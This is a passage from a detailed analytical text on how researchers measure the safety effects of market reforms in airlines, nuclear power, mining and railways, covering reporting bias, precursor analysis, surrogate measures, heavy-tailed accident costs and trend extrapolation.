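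Rose argues that reporting bias probably makes the link at small and medium-sized airlines look weaker than it is. If struggling airlines report a smaller share of their incidents, the true difference between them and prosperous airlines is larger than the recorded one. This is plausible, but the records also include incidents that the FAA reported. If inspectors watched struggling airlines more closely, a larger share of their incidents would have been recorded, and the link would look stronger than it is.

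Incidents that an airline cannot prevent cause a milder problem. Rose treats them as random noise, which makes estimates less precise without biasing them. They can still make an effect look smaller. If air traffic controllers cause 40 per cent of incidents, and low profits raise the number of other incidents by 20 per cent, total incidents rise by only 12 per cent.

Recorded counts of near midair collisions, in which two aircraft in flight come dangerously close, can change greatly in a few years. Moses and Savage report that the number per departure fell by 44 per cent between 1980 and 1982, then rose to two and a half times its 1982 level by 1987. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it should not, more than quadrupled between 1985 and 1986. News magazines ran cover stories about the increase in near collisions, and many people blamed deregulation.

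Some of the increase may have been real, since airlines were concentrating their flights at a few hub airports. But critics of the statistics pointed out that press coverage and labour disputes could affect how many near collisions people chose to report. The FAA also changed its reporting procedure in 1985, and the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* (1987) compares the figures from before and after. Meanwhile, new software began to report automatically when aircraft on controllers' screens came too close together. Rose notes that this appeared to raise the number of reported near collisions whether or not aircraft were coming close more often.

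Automatic reporting is an improvement because it doesn't rely on people who may have reasons to hide errors. But the years just after its introduction are the worst for studying trends, since a rise in reported errors may only reflect better reporting. A change of policy can also increase reporting. When a later head of the FAA, Randy Babbitt, encouraged controllers to report their own errors without fear of blame, reported errors rose by more than half in a year, and Flying magazine suggested that the new policy could be a large part of the reason.

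A term for each year, like the one in Rose's model, removes changes in reporting that affect all airlines equally, but not differences between airlines in how their reporting changed. Kanafani and Keeler found that new airlines had fewer reported near collisions than established ones, but Rose cautions in a review that the new airlines may just have been less likely to report them.

The choice of incident matters as well. Savage compared new and established US jet airlines in 1991–95 on three measures, each per 100,000 departures:

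- accidents and incidents combined, at 7.59 for the new airlines and 5.05 for the established ones
- near midair collisions, at 1.70 and 0.99
- pilot deviations, which are breaches of flight rules by pilots, at 1.48 and 2.46

The new airlines look 50 per cent worse on the first measure, 70 per cent worse on near collisions and 40 per cent better on pilot deviations. Savage reports that all three differences are statistically significant, though the new airlines' rate of pilot deviations is based on only about eleven events. Airlines that fly in busier airspace will have more near collisions regardless of who is at fault. Savage thought that a more careful study would probably find the new airlines less safe, but someone who looked only at pilot deviations could have concluded the opposite.

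### How competition could change reporting

A reform can bias a study of its own safety effects if it changes how firms report incidents. A reporting bias that stayed constant over time would do little harm, because it would cancel out of the comparison. After a reform, managers under pressure to meet production targets may leave borderline events out of the record, and a firm that has cut its staff may fail to notice some events. Competition could also increase reporting. A company that depends on the regulator's permission to operate may report everything to keep the regulator's trust, and a company that has just bought a plant may install its own reporting system in the same month, so that reporting and ownership change at the same time.

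The best evidence that reporting can change while safety stays about the same comes from France. In *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) studied the country's 58 reactors, whose managers must report any significant safety event to the regulator. Managers have reasons not to report, because a report may oblige them to make expensive repairs and their pay may depend on the plant's safety record. But they risk prosecution if inspectors discover that they hid an event.

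Since 2006, French law has required each *département* (a local government area) with a nuclear plant to help fund a local commission that questions the plant's managers and informs the public but cannot give the plant orders. The commissions' budgets range from about €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year, so some do little more than hold meetings while others hire independent experts. A plant's poor reputation might lead to more funding for its commission, so comparing budgets with safety could confuse cause and effect. Bizet and colleagues therefore used funding changes caused by errors in the local government's revenue forecasts, which should be unrelated to how well a plant is run.

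Bizet and colleagues then looked separately at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers cannot conceal because output drops and the regulator finds out. They also measured the production each reactor lost to unplanned stoppages, as a sign of how carefully its managers ran it. Hausman's study of the US plant sales also relies on automatic shutdowns.

Plants reported more events when their commissions had larger budgets, but there was no clear change in automatic shutdowns or lost production. The economists concluded that the commissions had made managers more likely to report events but had not significantly improved safety. They estimated that an extra €2,000 in a commission's budget raised compliance with the reporting rules by 1 per cent. The exact size of this effect is uncertain, since Bizet and colleagues had given a figure of €1,000 for a 1 per cent increase in reporting in a presentation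 a few months earlier. A later version of the study, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, again found more compliance and little or no direct effect on safety.

Judged only by the total number of reported events, public scrutiny would have seemed to make the reactors more dangerous. The study detected no improvement in safety, but with 234 annual observations of reactors, it could have missed a small one. Reactors made fewer unplanned uses of their safeguard systems, which managers also cannot hide, and this hints at an improvement. The economists add that managers may have become better at noticing events as well as more willing to report them.

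EDF owns all the French reactors, so the study does not test competition, but it does show that managers in a single company, under the same regulator and rules, report differently when outside pressure on them changes. A sale to a new owner would probably change that pressure more than a few thousand euros for a local commission does.

### Measuring safety effort

Maintenance, training and spending records avoid some of these problems. Airlines produce them every day, so data are plentiful. The records show directly whether a firm changed its behaviour after a reform, but the effect of that change on safety is harder to determine.

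*Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (Kennet, 1993) used complete histories of 42 jet engines operated by seven airlines, supplied by the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. After deregulation, the engines went longer between shop visits, but shutdowns did not increase. Deregulation remained a significant factor in the longer gaps after Kennet allowed for other influences on the timing. The study is valuable because it measured both maintenance effort and a result. Kennet interprets the findings to mean that competition led airlines to choose better overhaul schedules, and perhaps to improve the quality of the work by paying less attention to minor problems between scheduled visits.

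*A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (Kennet 1994) tests the idea of better schedules more directly. In the model, an airline compares the expected cost of running an engine for longer, including the risk that it fails, with the cost of overhauling it now. The model fits the engine histories from after deregulation well, but not those from before. So the airlines seem to have moved from schedules that made little economic sense to ones that kept their own costs down. But an airline does not bear all the harm from a crash, so the schedule that is best for the airline may still be too risky for its passengers.

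The finding on shutdowns also has limited statistical power. By the formula for comparing two counts, detecting a doubling of the shutdown rate would take about 75 shutdowns, or almost two per engine, and detecting a 20 per cent increase would take more than 20 per engine. Seven airlines are also too few to show what the weakest companies were doing. Accident data in Rose's review add some support. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54 per cent overall, and by 71 per cent for accidents that began with equipment failure. If airlines had been dangerously neglecting maintenance, the rate of equipment-failure accidents should have fallen more slowly than the rate of other accidents.

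Without the data on shutdowns, Kennet's longer intervals would have looked like a cut in safety. Spending figures usually lack such a check. *The Effect of Line Maintenance Activity on Airline Safety Quality* (Rhoades, Reynolds and colleagues, 2005) found that major US airlines that spent more on maintenance did more of it and had better overall safety quality. That supports using spending as a proxy, at least among similar airlines. But the newest twin-engine jets of the 1980s needed much less maintenance than older designs, as Moses and Savage point out, so an airline could spend less because it had bought better aircraft. An airline with an ageing fleet might spend more and still be less safe. Kanafani and Keeler's weak evidence that new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance is therefore hard to read as a sign of greater care.

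Inspection results also have a reporting problem, because the number of violations on record equals the number committed times the chance that an inspector finds them. That chance changed a great deal after deregulation. The number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and the agency admitted that it had skipped most routine inspections while it certified new operators. In 1984 it carried out a series of major audits and fined several well-known airlines heavily. Fines rose in the mid-1980s mainly because the FAA was inspecting airlines more closely, not because safety had collapsed.

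Pilots can report problems that inspectors miss. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, which Savage describes, 10 per cent said they were frequently pressed to fly aircraft with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40 per cent said they sometimes were. About half thought their aircraft had too many repairs outstanding. Moses and Savage found that pilots at airlines that had lost money in 1980–85 were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety. These pilots also had the most reason to fear for their pay and jobs, so their answers are not neutral evidence. Still, their answers agree with Rose's incident results for small and medium-sized airlines, and Savage took the two together as a sign that something was wrong at airlines in financial trouble.

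Measures of effort and counts of incidents are most convincing when they agree and have different weaknesses. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen) found that US nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and that their staff had less emergency training. Lax reporting at distant plants is an unlikely explanation, because it would have reduced the number of incidents on record. The training data support the same conclusion and don't depend on incident reports.

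After US airline deregulation, the average pilot became considerably less experienced and crews reported more postponed repairs, but accident rates kept improving. Moses and Savage suggest that airlines under regulation may have paid for more safety effort than they needed, or paid for it inefficiently, so they could cut back with little effect on safety. In a later paper, Savage raises a more worrying possibility: an airline's safety may partly depend on a stock of trained people, well-kept aircraft and spare parts that it built up in better years. An airline that cut maintenance and training would then draw on that stock for some time before its accident rate rose. Rose's model uses only the previous year's margin, so it could miss much of this delayed effect, and Rose could not separate the influence of earlier years in the data.

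Maintenance and training records would reveal a cut in maintenance or training years before accidents did. But to estimate how many extra accidents a 10 per cent cut in training would cause, a researcher needs to know how strongly training affects accidents. The researcher has to estimate that effect from the same sparse accident counts that the training data were supposed to replace.

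## From small failures to disasters

Incidents and maintenance records help show how market structure affects the risk of disaster only if they change along with that risk. If there were a fixed ratio of small failures to disasters, a researcher could compare the risk under two market structures by counting small failures, without observing a disaster. Many safety managers have believed in a fixed ratio since the 1930s.

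### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reviewed tens of thousands of industrial accident reports. In 1931 he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) distinguishes two claims that people have drawn from it: that the numbers always form a triangle, and that minor and severe events have similar causes.

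The triangle means little unless minor and fatal accidents have similar causes. Minor injuries outnumber deaths in almost any workplace, so the counts would form a triangle even if paper cuts and explosions had unrelated causes, and preventing paper cuts would then save no lives. The ratio also varies widely. Britain recorded 2,754 minor injuries for every death in the mid-1990s, while work in confined spaces produces barely more minor injuries than serious ones. Nobody can check Heinrich's own ratio, because the original files are lost.

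American mines are a good test of whether the causes are similar, because the law requires them to report deaths, injuries and certain near misses to the same agency. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) lists the ten most common causes of each for 2000–2012. The table shows the percentage of events due to five of these causes. Where a cause is missing from a top-ten list, the table gives the highest percentage it could have had.

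| Cause | Deaths | Injuries without lost time | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors) | 28.9 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| Machinery | 18.8 | 15.5 | 0.2 at most |
| Roof falls | 8.8 | 3.5 | 73.2 |
| Handling materials | 1.3 at most | 34.6 | 0.2 at most |
| Hand tools | 1.3 at most | 21.2 | 0.2 at most |

If a mining company halved its injuries from handling materials and hand tools, its minor injuries would fall by 28 per cent, but its deaths would fall by at most just over 1 per cent. Reported near misses are no better a guide to the causes of death, partly because a mine has to report an unplanned roof fall even if nobody is nearby, but doesn't have to report a truck that narrowly misses a miner.

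Critics of the triangle also point to national figures. Mehta (2018), in *Worker fatalities at 8-year high*, reports that the US rate of workplace incidents fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares the change in a rate over 23 years with a count over eight, and US employment had grown since the recession.

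### Precursor analysis

Under the *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) screen the event reports that nuclear plants must file and estimate how close each of the more serious events came to damaging a reactor's core, rather than assuming a fixed ratio. If something went wrong, such as a loss of power from the grid, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If safety equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the outage raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher.

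The calculation takes the failures that happened as given and estimates the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed. Suppose a plant loses grid power and has two backup generators, each with a 1 per cent chance of not starting, and a steam-driven pump with a 4 per cent chance of failing. If these failures are independent, the probability of losing all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.04, or 4 in a million. Real analyses also include operator errors, repairs and failures with a common cause, which can make the probability much higher.

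Adding up all the kinds of precursor gives the rate of disasters:

disaster rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is how often a kind of precursor occurs, and p is the probability that it leads to a disaster. Heinrich's triangle amounts to assuming that p is constant. A market reform could change both f and p.

Suppose that before a reform there are ten precursors a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster. The disaster rate is 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years. The new owners repair the faults that keep stopping production, which cuts precursors by 20 per cent to eight a year. They also employ fewer people at night and keep fewer spare parts, so each precursor is 50 per cent more likely to become a disaster. The disaster rate is now 8 × 0.00015 = 0.0012 a year, which is 20 per cent higher than before the reform. In this example, any increase of more than 25 per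 cent in the chance that a precursor becomes a disaster would outweigh the fall in precursors.

The count can also mislead if a reform changes the mix of precursors, even if each p stays the same. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter 2025) counts 74 precursors in 2015–2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk from all 74. With half as many of the other 72 and one more like those two, the count would have been 47 per cent lower but the total risk 15 per cent higher.

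This is why the NRC also tracks an index that weights each precursor by its probability of core damage. The index had no significant trend over the ten years. It is a better measure than a simple count, but two events make up most of its total, so it has much less statistical power.

Even the simple count has low power. Hunter takes the absence of rising trends as evidence that the plants' risk management and the NRC's own oversight are working. But with 74 events, a comparison of the first five years with the last five would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent rise in the frequency of precursors. Precursors involving emergency diesel generator failures reached 16 in the last three years, equalling the highest three-year total in the programme's history, and the test still found no significant trend. To detect the 20 per cent fall in the worked example, a researcher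 would need about 640 precursors, or 35 years of data on each side of the reform.

Changes in p are even harder to detect, because nobody observes p directly. The NRC calculates it with a computer model of each plant. The model includes the reliability of equipment and operators, much of it estimated from past experience. If a new owner gradually let emergency training decline, the true p could rise for years without changing the calculated one.

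### When a substitute measure is valid

Medical researchers have the same problem. A trial may need thousands of patients to show whether a drug prevents deaths, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but when a large American trial tested two of the drugs against a placebo, the patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo.

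In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that a substitute measure has to meet. Applied to market reforms, it is

P(disaster | measure, reform) = P(disaster | measure).

The reform must affect the probability of a disaster only through the measure, so that once we know the measure's value, knowing whether the reform took place would not change our estimate of that probability. The count of irregular heartbeats failed this test because the heart drugs also affected the heart in ways the count did not capture. The number of precursors in the worked example fails it because the reform also changed p.

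Meeting the criterion takes much more than a correlation. In a study of nuclear plant sales, Hausman presumed that the safety measures were positively correlated with the risk of disaster. That may well be true across plants, just as patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But a study of market structure depends on the correlation still holding after the reform.

Nobody can confirm that a measure meets the criterion for nuclear meltdowns, because that would take many meltdowns under both market structures. Evidence against a measure is easier to find. A reform that reduces incidents but also reduces operators per shift, the stock of spare parts or the testing of backup equipment probably affects the risk of disaster in a way that the incident count doesn't measure.

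Injury rates failed as a measure of safety at BP's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's injury rate had been low in the years before, and federal investigators concluded that this had misled BP about how well it was controlling the risk of explosions. They also reported that BP had pressed its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent after its merger with Amoco at the end of 1998.

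An injury rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and strained backs. A company that spends less on maintaining level gauges and replacing old vent stacks makes an explosion more likely without making falls more likely. Lower spending could therefore raise the risk of disaster without changing the injury rate, which Prentice's criterion rules out.

Other events at the refinery were much more informative. The investigators found that the same vent system had had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004, most of which released clouds of flammable vapour near the ground. Eight events in eleven years are far too few for a statistical comparison between refineries, but an engineer who knew how such a cloud can explode could have seen the danger from one or two.

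### What precursors can reveal

The mining data offer some evidence that small failures help to predict severe ones. Yorio and Moore used records of more than 27,000 mines to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The data contain 668 mine-years with at least one death. In the year before a death, mines had on average 1.21 near misses per 200,000 working hours, compared with 0.18 in other years.

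Much of this difference disappears when Yorio and Moore control for hours worked and for other types of injury. These controls matter because large mines have more working hours, injuries and deaths. The table shows how much one extra event of each type raises the odds of a death the following year.

| Type of event | Alone | With controls | 95 per cent interval, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
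| Permanently disabling injury | 563% | 37% | 5% to 82% |
| Injury with lost time | 10% | 1% | −1% to 2% |
| Injury without lost time | 19% | 1% | −2% to 4% |
| Near miss | 8% | 2% | 1% to 3% |

Near misses remain a significant predictor of deaths, but a mine would need about 35 more of them in a year to double its odds of a death. The two kinds of ordinary injury, which safety managers watch most closely, have no clear link to deaths once the controls are included. This fits the list of causes, since hand-tool injuries are rarely fatal.

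The model doesn't control for the type of mine, which could explain part of what remains. Nearly half of the mines in the data were sand and gravel operations, and a fifth were coal mines. Roof falls, which make up most of the near misses, happen underground, where mining is also more dangerous in other ways. So near misses may partly identify the mines that were always dangerous. But a researcher studying a change of ownership needs to know whether a mine becomes less deadly when it has fewer near misses.

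The study is also more about ordinary fatal accidents than disasters. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a year, so that a single catastrophe could not dominate the results. The explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, which killed 29 people, therefore counts the same as an accident that killed one. This is sensible for predicting deaths in general, but it removes the information needed to predict catastrophes.

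The Rail Safety and Standards Board, a British industry body, has a model that estimates risk from the precursors and consequences of about 130 kinds of accidental event. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) compares the model's results with estimates based only on the record of fatal accidents. For collisions between trains and road vehicles, 196 of which were fatal in 1967–2019, the two methods never differed by more than about 30 per cent. This is good evidence that precursors can be used to measure risk when there are enough accidents to check the results against.

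The methods agree less well on the rarer accidents in which trains collide with each other, derail or overrun the end of the track. Both show a large decline in risk since 2001, but the precursor model has always given the higher estimate. For 2016, it estimated 2.3 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.9 from the accident record.

The precursor model may be too pessimistic, but the accident record could also be too short. Britain had no fatal accidents of this kind from 2008 to 2019. If the true risk was 2.3 deaths a year and each fatal accident killed about four people, the average since 1967, there should have been about seven such accidents in that period. The chance of having none was then about one in a thousand. If the risk came mainly from rare accidents that kill 20 people, the chance of having none was about 25 per cent. The higher estimate is therefore believable only if much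 of the risk lies in accidents that are both rare and very severe.

### When a few accidents do most of the harm

A study that counts accidents gives each one the same weight. This does little damage if accidents are all about equally harmful, but harm often has a heavy tail, which means that a few extreme events account for much of the total. The usual model for this is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest harm in the data, the probability that an accident does more harm than x is

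P(harm > x) = (m/x)^α.

The number α is called the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.2, accidents that do at least ten times as much harm are about 16 times rarer (10^1.2). If α is greater than 1, the worst fraction q of accidents accounts for a share of the expected harm equal to

q^(1 − 1/α).

The table applies this to the worst 1 per cent of accidents.

| Tail index | Share of expected harm from the worst 1 per cent |
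|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 46% |
| 1.1 | 66% |

Suppose that α is 1.2 and a study covers 50 accidents. The worst 1 per cent of accidents do nearly half of the harm, but the probability that the study includes none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Researchers who missed them would on average estimate the harm per accident at only 54 per cent of its true value, and nothing in their data would reveal the mistake.

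Comparing two market structures is even harder. Suppose a reform leaves the number of accidents unchanged but doubles the share that are as bad as the worst 1 per cent were before. Expected harm rises by about 46 per cent. By the Poisson formula, detecting a doubling takes about 75 events, and only the extreme accidents count as events here. The study would need about 2,500 accidents under each market structure to collect 75 extreme ones in total, about 25 before the reform and 50 after it.

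Researchers can use their data more efficiently by fitting a Pareto distribution to all the accidents and estimating α. The standard error of the estimate is about α/√n for n accidents. The benefit is limited because expected harm is very sensitive to α when α is close to 1. The average harm per accident is mα/(α − 1), so a fall in α from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the average from 6m to 11m. Detecting that fall with 80 per cent power would take more than 4,000 accidents, even if harm followed a Pareto distribution exactly.

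### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit another train nearly head-on at a combined speed of 209 kilometres an hour. The crash started a fire and killed 31 people.

When the crash happened, Evans (2000) had finished *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, an analysis of accidents in 1967–1997, but the journal had not yet published it. The crash was far more severe than any earlier British accident involving modern trains, so Evans had to raise the estimates of current and future deaths. To avoid hindsight, Evans left the main text unchanged and put the revised figures in a postscript. The paper is therefore an unusually clear record of what researchers believed just before a rare event and how much that one event changed the estimates.

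The Ladbroke Grove crash also changed the assessment of privatisation, which began in April 1994. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, found fewer accidents of every class than earlier trends predicted, but the crash pushed deaths in collisions and derailments above the predicted number.

The list of accidents in Evans's 2020 paper shows how much this one crash affects average severity. From 1967 until privatisation, 71 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns killed an average of 3.7 people each. The ten since then killed an average of 6.0, but without Ladbroke Grove, where a driver passed a red signal, the average for the other nine is 3.2. Accidents therefore became much more severe after privatisation if Ladbroke Grove is included, and slightly less severe if it is excluded.

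Neither average is good evidence about privatisation. Two of the 71 earlier accidents, at Hither Green in 1967 and Clapham Junction in 1988, killed more people than Ladbroke Grove. If the severity of accidents had not changed, a group of ten accidents would include at least one as deadly as Ladbroke Grove about a quarter of the time.

The crash also shows why precursors are a better guide to how often accidents happen than to how bad they will be. Since 1967, fifteen fatal accidents have begun with a train passing a red signal into the path of another train. Fourteen of them killed between one and seven people each, for a total of 43, or about three per accident. The fifteenth, Ladbroke Grove, killed as many people as ten typical crashes of its kind.

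### The size of nuclear accidents

The number of people on board limits the deaths in a train crash, but nuclear accidents have no such obvious limit, and their costs vary far more. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 and estimates the cost of each in 2013 dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Accidents that cost at least $20 million became much less frequent per reactor after the 1970s. By 2014 there were 2 or 3 for every 1,000 reactor-years, or about one a year worldwide.

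The distribution of costs also changed. Among accidents above $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier. For the later period, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a tail index of about 0.55. A Pareto distribution with an index below 1 has an infinite average. Real costs are finite, so the average depends on the cost of the largest possible accident, which nobody knows. If that maximum were ten times the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster instead of equal to it, the expected cost per accident would almost triple.

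Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, extended the data to 216 events. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 per cent of the total cost, and the ten costliest events for about 94 per cent. If researchers divided the world's reactors into two groups and compared the total cost of their accidents, the difference would mostly reflect which group contained Fukushima.

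Wheatley and colleagues go further and argue that the largest accidents are "dragon-kings", events too extreme even for the heavy-tailed distribution that fits the others. They suggest that beyond some point an accident escapes control and failures cascade. If so, extrapolating from smaller accidents would underestimate the largest ones. The evidence for dragon-kings is thin. In the data on radiation releases, four of the 15 largest events form a separate cluster, and a test of whether they differ from the rest gives a p-value of 0.04. For costs, the p-values are around 0.1. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima stand out on both measures. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applies more outlier tests and accepts the dragon-kings, but notes that the tests lose power when they cover the 20 largest events.

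Critics object that past accidents can't be treated as a sample of future ones, because the industry changes its designs and procedures after each disaster and no two reactors are quite alike. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with clients who learn from losses, yet still find stable patterns. In their own analysis, they allowed for a falling accident rate and found that the distribution of costs had been stable since 1980. Their reply is a reasonable defence of using the data, but it can't show that the pattern will continue after the reforms that followed Fukushima.

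Engineers who calculate risks from models of individual plants have a different objection. Statistical studies tend to find more accidents than the models predict, but many of the models cover only normal operation and faults that start inside the plant. The engineers argue that the gap exists because the models leave out earthquakes and floods, and that the method itself is sound.

The explanation for the heavier tail is the most doubtful part. In the 2016 paper, Wheatley and colleagues write that past reforms "apparently spawned" the dragon-kings, by suppressing moderate accidents while extreme ones grew worse. That would be a real case of the worked example, in which small failures become less common and the risk of disaster rises. They date the change to about 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. But the two disasters that dominate the later data happened at a Soviet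 reactor of a very different design and at a Japanese plant hit by a tsunami, and it is hard to see how reforms after Three Mile Island could have made either of them worse. The researchers also mention better reporting of smaller accidents, which could explain part of the fall in the median.

Their forecasts are uncertain too. The 2015 paper gives a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, with "tremendous estimation uncertainty". The 2016 paper lengthens that period to 60 to 150 years. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, used a much larger database of precursors and attributed 95 per cent of the risk to causes outside the plant. They calculated that new designs that addressed these causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years of operating the world's reactors.

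If external causes dominate even roughly that much, most of the risk depends on protection such as flood walls and backup power, and little depends on the everyday faults that an owner has most reason to fix.

Wheatley and colleagues suggest that future research compare accidents in restructured markets with those in monopolies and state-run systems. Their data contain 59 accidents above $20 million since 1980. Even if these came from two groups of reactors with equal exposure, a study would have 80 per cent power only if one group had at least 2.2 times as many accidents as the other. It could detect a difference in severity only if one group's tail index were about twice the other's, such as 0.8 against 0.4.

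## Separating a market reform from new technology and new safety rules

Accident rates in airlines and railways were falling long before governments reformed the markets, so the rate would probably be lower after a reform even if the reform itself made travel less safe. Japan's railways had 76 train accidents per billion train-kilometres in the 16 years before privatisation and 22 in the 20 years after it, a fall of about 70 per cent. Privatisation is very unlikely to have caused the whole fall.

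Supporters of American airline deregulation nevertheless answered critics by pointing to the steady decline in deaths per passenger-mile, as McKenzie and Shughart describe in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*. But the effect of a reform is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody observes the counterfactual, so researchers have to construct it, usually from the trend before the reform.

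### Harm during a decline

An accident rate can fall every year after a reform and still be higher than it would have been without the reform. For example, an industry's accident rate might be falling by 7 per cent a year, about the pace that has halved the worldwide risk of dying on a flight every decade. If a reform slows the decline to 5 per cent a year, the rate after ten years will be 60 per cent of its starting level (0.95¹⁰) instead of 48 per cent (0.93¹⁰), a difference of 24 per cent.

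To look for such an effect, researchers can extend the equation that Rose fitted to yearly accident rates:

ln(accident rate) = B₀ + B₁t + B₂D + B₃D(t − T)

Here t is the year, T is the year of the reform, and D is 0 before the reform and 1 from then on. B₁ is the trend before the reform, B₂ is any sudden jump, and B₃ is the change in the trend. In the example, B₁ = ln 0.93 ≈ −0.073, B₂ = 0, and B₃ = ln(0.95/0.93) ≈ 0.021.

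The reform's effect is hard to separate from a trend because the reform indicator D and time t rise together. In a long record with as many years before the reform as after it, their correlation is 0.87, and a straight line through time accounts for three quarters of the variation in D. Only the remaining quarter helps to estimate the jump, so the estimate's standard error doubles. A study that allows for a trend therefore needs four times as many accidents. Detecting a 20 per cent jump with 80 per cent power takes about 3,800 accidents, compared with 950 if the rate had been flat.

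A change in the trend is harder still to detect over short periods. If a study has N accidents spread evenly over L years on each side of the reform, the standard error of B₃ is about

√(48/N) / L.

Detecting the slowdown from 7 to 5 per cent would take about 8,300 accidents with ten years of data on each side of the reform. With twenty years on each side, it would take about 2,100, because the two trends have longer to diverge. US airlines had 624 accidents in 1968–89, and a record of that size and length would give about a 13 per cent chance of detecting the slowdown.

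### US airlines after 1978

Rose found no significant effect of deregulation on the accident rates of large US airlines, either as a sudden jump or as a change that grew with time. Actual rates stayed close to Rose's projection of the 1955–77 trend, though they were slightly above it in 1987–90, the last four years in the data. Rose thought four years were too few to tell a real increase from chance, and doubted that an effect that took ten years to appear should be blamed on deregulation.

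The risk of death followed a similar pattern. Barnett and Higgins found that the passenger death risk per domestic jet flight fell by two thirds between 1971–78 and 1979–86, or by about 13 per cent a year. For the established trunk airlines, they put the risk in 1977–86 at a quarter of its early-1970s level and a tenth of its early-1960s level. By those figures, the risk fell by a factor of 2.5 in the first decade and a factor of four in the second, so the improvement did not slow down. However, these estimates depend on a small number of crashes.

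Much of the improvement would probably have come without deregulation, since flying became safer in other countries too. Insurance Journal gives Barnett's worldwide figures as one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 750,000 in 1978–87. The world total includes American flights, so it is not a clean comparison group, but most of the world's airlines had not undergone a comparable reform.

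Savage later used data up to 1996 and got different results from different methods. In a repeat of Rose's regression with the longer record, deregulation still had no detectable effect on the trend. Savage then fitted a trend to 1960–78 only and projected it forward. The accident rate had levelled off around 1980, and by the mid-1990s it was far above the projection. Deaths per passenger-mile, however, followed their earlier trend until a run of five very deadly crashes in 1994–96.

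The choice of starting year probably explains part of the disagreement. The table shows Savage's figures for the average yearly percentage change in each decade.

| Decade | Accidents per departure | Fatal accidents per departure |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| 1960s | −5.6 | −3.9 |
| 1970s | −8.2 | −7.9 |
| 1980s | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| 1990s (to 1996) | +0.8 | −13.4 |

Accidents per departure hardly fell in the 1950s, so the average decline up to 1978 is about 5.4 per cent a year if the trend starts in 1955 and about 6.8 per cent if it starts in 1960. Extended 18 years to 1996, the steeper trend gives a projected accident rate almost a quarter lower than the other trend does, so the same accidents in 1996 look considerably worse by comparison.

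The table also allows a rough check on how reliable extrapolation is, because the trend changed in decades without deregulation. The accident rate was 41 per cent below the projection from the 1950s trend by 1970, and 24 per cent below the projection from the 1960s trend by 1980, but 90 per cent above the projection from the 1970s trend by 1990. This last break is the largest, and the only one in which the rate was worse than projected, so it gives critics of deregulation some evidence. But if breaks like the first two are normal, the rate would have to be more than double the projection to be clearly unusual, and two earlier breaks are very little evidence of what is normal.

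Savage attributes the levelling off to slower technological change. The large gains of the 1960s and 1970s came with jets and better air traffic control. In 1996 the control system was much the same as in 1980, and Boeing 727s and DC-9s still made up the core of the domestic fleet. Blaming deregulation for the lost progress would require arguing that it held the technology back, which Savage finds far-fetched. Those jets were so successful that airlines would probably have kept them without deregulation, and falling fuel prices made it less worthwhile to replace them. The government, not the airlines, was responsible for modernising air traffic control. This explanation seems right, but it rests on a judgement about aircraft and budgets that no regression on these data could confirm.

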